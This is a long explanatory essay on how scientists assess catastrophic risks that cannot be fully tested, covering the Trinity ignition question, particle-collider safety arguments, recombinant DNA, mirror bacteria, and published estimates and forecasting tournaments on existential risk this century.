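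Without a full test, scientists can look for reassurance by calculating a technology's effects from established theory, finding similar events that have already happened in nature, testing part of the technology, or starting small and watching for warning signs as they scale it up. A natural event is useful only if it resembles the artificial one in the relevant ways. Starting small works for a bomb, whose effects grow with its size, but it may not work for a microbe, since a single escaped cell can multiply.

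Scientists have tried these methods on very different technologies:

| Technology | Feared outcome | Main check | Who judged the risk | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb, 1945 | The explosion ignites the atmosphere | Calculation from nuclear theory | Physicists working on the bomb | Later measurements supported the calculation |
| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Altered microbes spread cancer | A pause, followed by guidelines for laboratories | Mostly the biologists doing the research | Decades of work caused no known disaster |
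| Particle colliders, from 1999 | The products of a collision destroy the Earth | Theory, and comparison with cosmic rays | Mostly physicists chosen by the laboratories | Critics found gaps in the arguments, but no sign of danger |
| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Infections that immune systems can't stop | A risk assessment before anyone can build one | Scientists from many fields, including some who had worked towards building one | The danger looks plausible, and nobody can safely test it in full |

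### Trinity and Castle Bravo

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer travelled to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases cool. They concluded that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a chain reaction was very low, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, the question was still unsettled in the autumn of 1944. The first test of the bomb, codenamed Trinity, went ahead in July 1945 without those measurements.

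Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument for safety in a 1946 report, a year after the test. Fusion would heat the air, but the hot electrons in it would give off X-rays, which would carry energy away because air is transparent to them. The reaction could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Even with pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen would fuse, they found that losses always exceeded gains, although the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", shrank as the temperature rose. They conceded that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

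That support came in the 1950s, several years after Trinity, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered. Nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's team had assumed. The experiment was a safe, small-scale test of the quantity the argument most depended on.

In an interview published in 1959, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. Bethe told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". As a threshold,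 though, a three-in-a-million risk to the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 comes to an average of about 7,000 deaths. The people who judged whether the danger was acceptable were building the weapon themselves, in secret, during a war.

In the next decade, bomb physicists got an important calculation wrong. On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. They had predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. Fallout reached some of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers had left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy.

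The comparison is a little unfair to the Trinity calculation. Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict the size of an explosion, while Teller's group was trying to show that a fire couldn't spread even under exaggerated assumptions, so its conclusion could tolerate larger errors. But exaggerating the reactions considered doesn't help if the dangerous one was left out. Teller's report did omit a reaction, though this made no difference to whether the air would burn. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon, and that nuclear tests had doubled the relative amount of this carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s.

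### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and his coauthors propose a way of allowing for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can give only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe *if* its argument is sound. The probability that people need is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report concludes that the risk is 1 in a billion. The report looks very solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we still think a catastrophe unlikely, and put the chance at 1 in 1,000. Then

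P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about 1 in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. If the authors did more work and lowered their own estimate to 1 in a trillion, the total would barely change.

The correction matters only for very low estimates, and it tends to raise them. If a report puts a risk at 10 percent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw makes almost no difference. A mistake could mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but when the reported risk is 1 in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher.

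A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the physical theory of his day didn't include radioactivity, which helps keep the planet hot. Castle Bravo's designers had an adequate theory, but their model was too narrow. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

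It is much harder to choose a value for P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Here is the same example with four values for it. The last column is the risk multiplied by a population of eight billion.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
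| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 16 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

A bad argument can have a true conclusion. A bridge usually holds even if the engineer made a mistake in proving that it would. P(X|not A) should therefore be roughly the credence someone would have had in X without the argument, based on everything else they know. It should be higher if the likely mistakes would hide a danger, as happened at Castle Bravo.

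P(X|not A) also has to match what counts as a flaw. Kent's own paper misstated one figure by a factor of two, and he didn't correct it until 2015, but none of his conclusions changed. Ord and colleagues mention a survey of two leading journals in which about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying. If P(not A) includes errors like these, P(X|not A) should be much lower, because very few of them could hide a catastrophe.

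### Particle colliders

Physicists had to defend a safety argument in public in 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. The worry was about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain a third kind of quark in addition to the two in ordinary nuclei. If a collision made a stable, negatively charged strangelet, it might attract nuclei and convert them one after another, until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres in radius. As *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts, the physicist Frank Wilczek called this "not plausible", but his comments set off a surge of press questions. A panel of physicists then reported that theory "firmly excluded" such a disaster.

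The panel also used Hut and Rees's cosmic-ray argument, which is based on the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of natural collisions. But when a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, whatever it makes flies onwards at great speed. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly and have more time to react with the matter around it.

A second group, led by Alvaro de Rujula at CERN, the European physics laboratory, tried to close this gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced by these collisions, and some strangelets would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them, which astronomers would see as extra supernovae. From the observed number of supernovae, the group calculated that the risk was less than 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned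 ten years.

Kent multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thinks no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The same calculation gives 60,000 expected deaths for the Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000. In the first version of its paper, the panel had said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, but by then, as he understands it, the US government had already approved the collider, partly because of the original version. De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

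Kent says these numbers are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it, and that the true risk may well be zero. If the risk were exactly at the Brookhaven panel's limit, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk that high. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the limit would be about three times as high.

Kent himself proposes a very strict limit, based on British rules on radioactive waste. Those rules aimed to keep the yearly chance of an event that would kill about five people below 1 in a million. He calculates that a consistent limit for an event that would kill everyone would be about 1 in a million billion per year. No safety argument could meet that standard by itself, because the chance of an error in it would always be far greater. If the chance of a flaw were 1 in 1,000, P(X|not A) would have to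 be below 1 in a trillion to meet the limit. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a looser test, which would accept any risk smaller than the risk from asteroids, or roughly 1 in a billion per year. Kent replies that an unavoidable natural danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. He is right, and his point about the 120 deaths doesn't depend on his own limit.

The supernova argument also has about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument has about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to exclude. Kent had warned earlier, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that the habits of ordinary research are a poor guide to such risks. Scientists often dismiss an idea with a 1 percent chance of being correct, but a 1 percent chance of an error that could destroy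 the Earth is alarming.

In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark objected that the cosmic-ray argument ignored the observation selection effect. They corrected for it with a model of when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, because later ones would have had less time to produce observers before being destroyed. Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that the risk from colliders was below 1 in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues present this as a flaw that went unnoticed for the collider's first five years. But if Thomas is right that the anthropic shadow doesn't exist, there may have been nothing to correct. Experts still disagree about whether the original argument was sound, which is a reason not to put P(not A) too low.

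CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which started in 2008, raised a different fear, that it might create a black hole. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each designed to work if the previous one failed:

- Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay almost at once.
- If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived.
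- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each of the three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and these chances were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But if there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance that all three relied on the same false assumption, the chance that all three were wrong would rise to about 1 in 10,000.

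Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but Mangano once mentioned a figure of less than 1 in 10^40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself. The collider's safe operation adds very little evidence of safety, because sixteen years without a disaster would rule out, at the 95 percent level, only annual risks above about 17 percent.

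Ord and colleagues calculated what someone would have to believe to justify running the collider based on its safety report. Suppose people would accept an average of 1,000 deaths, and the report has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the report is flawed must then be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought this too bold to assume without a substantial argument.

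Such an argument may exist, at least for strangelets. According to Kent, the disaster requires that strange matter be stable, that negatively charged strangelets be possible, and that the collider be able to make them. If each of these had a 1 in 100 chance given the previous ones, the chance of all three would be 1 in a million, well below 0.15 percent, even without evidence from the Moon or the stars. These numbers are only illustrative, and a mistake about the physics of strange matter could affect all three. But there is some basis for estimating P(X|not A), and Ord and colleagues seem too reluctant to do so.

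### Should we be afraid of everything?

No argument is perfect, so the formula never gives a risk of zero. Someone could therefore use it to demand a halt to any activity, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two tiny risks cancel out.

This answer works for pencils, and to some extent for colliders. Kent accepts that collider research has some chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, and that this chance isn't necessarily small compared with 1 in a million billion. If the risk of disaster is that low, refusing to run the experiment could be as dangerous as running it. If the risk is 1 in a million, it is much harder to believe that the chance of saving lives offsets it, because an equally specific benefit would then have to offset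 a specific mechanism for disaster.

A related objection is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gets their way by threatening a harm so enormous that even a tiny probability of it seems to outweigh everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), discussing artificial intelligence, replies that the objection does not apply when the claimed chance of disaster is far from tiny. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger before the 1986 launch, although they too lacked a large set of trials for calculating a probability. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether the claimed chances are reliable.

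The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that Ord and his coauthors were wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the risk in their example would be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times what the report claimed. More doubt about their method would lower this estimate, but slowly.

The formula shows that a very low risk estimate deserves little trust unless there are independent reasons to think the disaster unlikely. It doesn't justify fear of every disaster someone can imagine. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations. They also suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second argues, as devil's advocate, that the danger is real, and that each team criticise the other's work.

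### Recombinant DNA

Biological dangers seldom depend on an exotic mechanism, since microbes already multiply and kill people. In the 1970s, biologists learned to move genes between species using recombinant DNA. According to the essay *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026), the biologists voluntarily halted research because they feared it might create a cancer that could spread from person to person. In 1975, about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, California, to agree on guidelines, and then lifted the halt. The guidelines called for stricter containment in experiments that seemed more dangerous, and for weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

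Asilomar is an example of staged use. The feared harm could vary in scale, so a few infected laboratory workers might have served as a warning before anyone else fell ill. This warning would have been less reliable for cancer, which can take years to appear, and an infection might have spread widely by then. Biologists could relax the rules as confidence grew.

According to the essay, the decades of research that followed passed "without incident". That could be because the guidelines prevented a disaster or because there was never much danger. Either way, the biologists gave up little, since they lost some time but kept most of the benefits of a very useful technique.

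### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form. Natural proteins use almost only left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of them. Nobody has made one, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because its small steps can't reverse so many molecules at once. Researchers therefore can't study a natural analogue, as they could with cosmic rays.

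In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe. Immune systems recognise natural bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. Most antibiotics wouldn't work against it because they also depend on the handedness of molecules. Doctors might develop new treatments for people, but the WHO thinks it would probably be impossible to protect every other species. Two of the scientists write in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology, which they expect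 to be possible in 10 to 30 years.

This is a rare attempt to judge how dangerous a technology is before developing it, or the colour of a ball before drawing it from Bostrom's urn. Researchers can safely test some of the argument on mirror proteins, which can't reproduce. Science Focus reports that such molecules seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses than natural ones. This makes them promising as medicines, but it also fits the fear that mirror bacteria would evade immunity. Tests on single molecules can't show whether a whole mirror cell would find enough food inside an animal to multiply. The only direct test would be to build one, and a leak might be impossible to reverse. This is presumably why the 38 scientists, unlike the biologists at Asilomar, don't want to rely on containment.

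The American Association of Immunologists (AAI (2025)) reported that one specialist, a Dr. Perrin, thought the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond, what makes a microbe harmful, and the many drugs available. *Nuclear Before Trinity* calls the risks of mirror life "well-characterized", which overstates what is known about an organism that doesn't exist.

But a mistake in the mirror-life warning would probably mean that the risk is lower, since the warning treats a disaster as plausible, whereas the collider reports concluded that a disaster was extremely unlikely, so a mistake in them could only matter if the risk was higher. Even if the mirror-life warning has only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, that is still a very high chance that a released mirror bacterium would be catastrophic, and the expected benefits are small. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*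 (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) mentions hopes for more stable medicines and long-term information storage. WHO replies to the medical case that chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules without a living cell.

By 2026 many institutions had expressed concern, but few had imposed limits. ECOticias reports that nearly 100 experts signed a statement against creating mirror life at a February 2025 meeting named after the one at Asilomar. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the main British research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board found that the ability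 to make mirror life was growing and laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to stop. WHO reports that some scientists would stop before building a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins. This would prevent some useful research. Stopping only before the finished cell would prevent much less, but by then any laboratory that wanted to go further would already have most of the parts.

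## Where do the estimates for this century come from, and how far can they be trusted?

Many people have estimated the chance that humanity will survive this century, but nobody has measured it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Of the sources, 45 percent relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. These included every source on artificial intelligence (AI).

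Most of the well-known totals are one author's judgement. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change (2006), assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year only to work out how much weight to give to people in the future.

Other totals come from asking a group. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) polled the participants at a conference in Oxford. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the results of a 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) instead bases its estimate on the number of people born so far.

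| Source | Outcome | Time span | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Humanity fails to survive | Five centuries | 30% | Own judgement, partly from the doomsday argument |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential catastrophe | This century | At least 25% | Own judgement |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | At least 50% | Own judgement |
| Stern Review, 2006 | Extinction | A century | 9.5% | Assumption of 0.1% per year |
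| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% | Median of an informal survey |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Existential catastrophe | This century | 10–20% | His summary of typical estimates |
| Simpson, 2016 | Extinction | To 2100 | 13% | Doomsday argument |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | Own judgement, cause by cause |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% | Median after months of debate |
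| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% | Median after months of debate |

People most often misreport the highest figure, which comes from Rees. He wrote that "our present civilisation on Earth" had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of lasting the century. Simpson cites this as a 50 percent chance of human extinction, which Rees didn't claim. Leslie's 30 percent risk over five centuries is only about 7 percent per century if the hazard rate is constant.

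The estimates aren't independent either. In 2013 Bostrom called 10 to 20 percent typical, citing figures that included the 19 percent from his own survey and the 9.5 percent implied by the Stern Review's assumption. Ten estimates in a table therefore provide much less evidence than ten separate measurements would.

### The doomsday argument

Leslie and Simpson both use the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all humans, past and future. Simpson puts the number of births so far at about 100 billion, so a person alive today is roughly the 100 billionth human born. If the total were 2 trillion or more, that person would be among the first 5 percent of all humans, and a random draw has only a 5 percent chance of landing there. We should therefore be 95 percent confident that the total is below 2 trillion. At 140 million births a year, the remaining 1.9 trillion would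 take about 13,600 years.

More generally, if *r* people have been born so far, the chance that no more than *B* others will follow is

*B* / (*B* + *r*)

When Simpson wrote, 84 years of the century remained, enough for about 11.8 billion births. The formula gives 11.8 / 111.8, or 10.5 percent. Simpson also allows for up to three times more or fewer past births, and gets 13 percent. He describes this as roughly 0.2 percent per year, although that rate would come to about 15 percent over 84 years. Beard and colleagues report his result as 20 percent for the next century, presumably by multiplying 0.2 percent by 100.

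The answer changes far more if we count years instead of births. The astrophysicist Richard Gott argued that people are unlikely to live at a special moment in the history of their species. Given that humanity has existed for 200,000 years, the same formula gives a 0.05 percent chance that it ends within the next hundred, about 250 times lower than the figure from births. The two answers differ because far more people are born in a year now than in the Stone Age. Counting births seems more natural if we imagine drawing a person at random, but it's uncomfortable that the estimate depends so much on this choice.

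The doomsday argument treats a person's birth rank as evidence about how many humans will ever live. Suppose that totals of 200 billion and 20 trillion are equally likely at first. Any particular birth rank around 100 billion is a hundred times as probable with the smaller total, because each rank has a 1 in 200 billion chance instead of 1 in 20 trillion. A well-known objection is that a world with a hundred times as many people also offers a hundred times as many chances to exist. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence counts as evidence for the larger population, so the two factors cancel and the odds are even again.

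Simpson finds a preference for more observers paradoxical, because it would lead everyone to think that they live unusually early in history. He also argues that it gives no reason to expect our civilisation to be large, since a universe can contain many observers by having many small civilisations.

This reply depends on Simpson's assumption that the total number of observers is fixed while the typical size of a civilisation varies, so that if civilisations are smaller, there are more of them. If astronomy and biology fix the number of inhabited planets instead, larger civilisations mean more observers, and the factors cancel as before. He appeals to the limited energy available to any one civilisation, but that energy could support vastly more people than have lived so far.

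Even people who accept the argument should be careful with the 13 percent. It uses no information about actual dangers, so it would be the same in a world that had just abolished nuclear weapons as in one about to use them. It would also fall if people lived much longer and had fewer children. Beard and colleagues rate this kind of argument "Very Low" for rigour, but think it might help people choose a prior, which matters a great deal when there is so little other evidence.

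### Estimates by cause

The estimates differ widely on the causes of the risk, which the totals don't show. The next table compares the Oxford survey, Ord's list in *The Precipice* and the tournament. Ord's column is for existential catastrophe, and the others are for extinction. A dash means the table has no separate figure for that cause.

| Cause | Oxford survey, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Specialists, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
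|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | – | – | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Climate change and other environmental damage | – | 0.2% | – | – |
| Other or unforeseen human causes | – | 5.3% | – | – |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | – | 0.01% | – | – |
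| Total | 19% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The Oxford survey was a quick exercise, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take it "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, though some participants may have left a question blank to mean zero. In 2008 the participants rated molecular nanotechnology weapons level with AI as the greatest danger, but Ord's list twelve years later had no separate entry for them. Since nobody had built these weapons in the meantime, a change in opinion seems a better explanation than a reduced danger.

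Survey medians can also mislead when they are combined. Suppose three people estimate the chance that someone builds a dangerous technology and the chance that it then causes extinction. One says 90 and 10 percent, one says 10 and 90, and one says 50 and 50. Multiplying each person's two answers gives extinction estimates of 9, 9 and 25 percent, with a median of 9, but multiplying the two median answers gives 25 percent. Beard and colleagues warn that the two methods can give substantially different results, and neither result need match what a typical respondent believes.

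Ord's figures are his own judgements, made after studying each danger. He presents them as right to within an order of magnitude, and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means about 3 to 30 percent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* asks whether the numbers still suggest more precision than he can justify. The essay also points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned artificial intelligence" covers. The term might cover only systems that don't try to do what their operators want, or also other disasters involving AI.

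Ord's 1 in 6 depends heavily on his estimate for AI. Without AI, his other estimates combine to about 9 percent, and more than half of this comes from "unforeseen" and "other" human causes. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together contribute only 0.3 percentage points. Almost all of his total therefore comes from technologies that are still being developed or that nobody has thought of yet. Leaving room for surprises is reasonable, but it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish a 3 percent chance of a fatal surprise from a 0.3 percent chance.

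Ord's total also allows for the possibility that people will respond to the dangers. Beard and his coauthors generally assume that efforts to reduce risk continue at their present level, so an estimate on their assumptions could be higher than Ord's even if they agreed with him about the dangers themselves. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen.

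### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to improve on single judgements and quick polls by making people defend their forecasts. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed teams. In the fourth stage, each mixed team saw another's arguments before its members settled on their final forecasts.

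The organisers counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent.

The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but on engineered pathogens in relative terms. The specialists' estimate of the extinction risk from engineered pathogens was 100 times the superforecasters', compared with about 8 times for AI and 7 times for nuclear war. The groups also ranked the dangers differently. Superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to end the species, while specialists thought the pathogen more likely. Ord had thought engineered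 pandemics more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war.

The superforecasters' estimate of 1 percent is still ten times the softer bound on natural extinction, 0.1 percent per century. They also thought AI and nuclear war were much more likely than natural causes to end the species. So they agreed with the specialists that human activity is the greater danger, but thought the risk was lower.

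The organisers hoped that the two groups would learn from each other and move closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite prize money for persuasive arguments.

If both sides were weighing evidence, four months of sharing it should have narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when their forecasts would not be tested soon. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

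That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Someone who expects the danger to come from machines not yet built has no reason to make unusual short-range forecasts, so the two sides can agree about the next few years and still disagree about what very capable machines would do.

Some participants blamed the format. One said their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback could take more than a week to arrive. Another thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and others complained of careless answers. But a smaller exercise with more focused discussion began with an even wider gap. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent,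 and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

### What happened to the short-range forecasts?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

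Individual forecasters, though, did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing will change or to extend the current trend. The group's median forecast did better than most individuals, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, most clearly on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

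The four AI results are only weak evidence that the experts are also right about extinction. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of large language models probably caused all four, so together they count as little more than a single result and favour the experts' forecasts by perhaps 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. They also concern how fast AI improves, which is only part of the question of whether it will kill everyone.

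The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI when asked to suppose that AI would match or exceed people at most intellectual work by 2070. If events since 2022 have made that much more likely, their overall estimate should rise too. But even under that supposition, they put the risk at only about 1 percent, well below the specialists' 3 percent.

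The experts were not generally better than the superforecasters at forecasting technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million, and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were further off.

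The most accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long-range risks either. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various dangers by 2100 were all close to zero. This is disappointing, because the hope was to use short-range accuracy to judge whom to believe about the rest of the century. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030, but accuracy over eight years may still be a poor guide to accuracy over eighty.

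### What calibration can mean

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Checking this requires observing many outcomes, but human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to observe it.

The usual way of scoring forecasts also fails for human extinction. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If people are still here in 2101, a 6 percent forecast of extinction will score 0.0036, a 1 percent forecast will score 0.0001, and a forecast of zero will score 0, the best possible. Normally, the large penalty for being surprised by an event discourages people from forecasting zero. But nobody would be left to impose that penalty after extinction, so anyone who cared only about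 their score should forecast zero, whatever they believed.

The tournament therefore rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring. Participants who did this well gave lower estimates for every source of extinction. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. That counts slightly against their judgement, but someone can predict other people's forecasts well without knowing what will happen, for example by predicting a mistake that everybody makes.

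Betting has the same problem. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on whether humans will be extinct by 2100, but it can't reward anyone for being right about extinction, so it asks users to answer in good faith. Beard and colleagues mention a proposal to trade something useful in a disaster, such as access to a survival shelter. They also suggest markets in related events that people would survive, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon. People could check the prices in these markets, but going from the chance of a near miss to the chance of extinction would still take judgement.

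In other fields, researchers test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Beard and colleagues doubt that this can work for existential risk, because there is no obvious way to tell how success at short-range forecasts relates to success at long-range ones. The 2025 results support this doubt. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the near future, and their accuracy fell considerably when they forecast more than twelve months ahead.

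A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts in this field, where it takes so long to find out whether a forecast was accurate. Two of the three later helped to report the tournament's results. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay by someone who usually believes forecasting sites' predictions, concludes that no combined forecast of existential risk looks reliable.

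### Would better questions help?

Beard and colleagues think researchers should still use expert opinion. They recommend methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. This at least forces people to explain an unusual estimate, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has. Discussion also sometimes pushes groups towards extreme views.

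The person asking the questions can also influence the answers. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease whether a natural disease could kill a billion people, they tended to say no. He challenged them to explain why it was impossible and asked what properties such a disease would need. Afterward, only one still ruled it out. Manheim may have helped them reconsider a reflexive answer, but he also asked them to justify "impossible" more than "possible".

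Estimates from models still depend on judgement. Beard and his coauthors describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both use the same simple model, which multiplies the chance that someone catches a virus in the laboratory by the chance that it then escapes, but their results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

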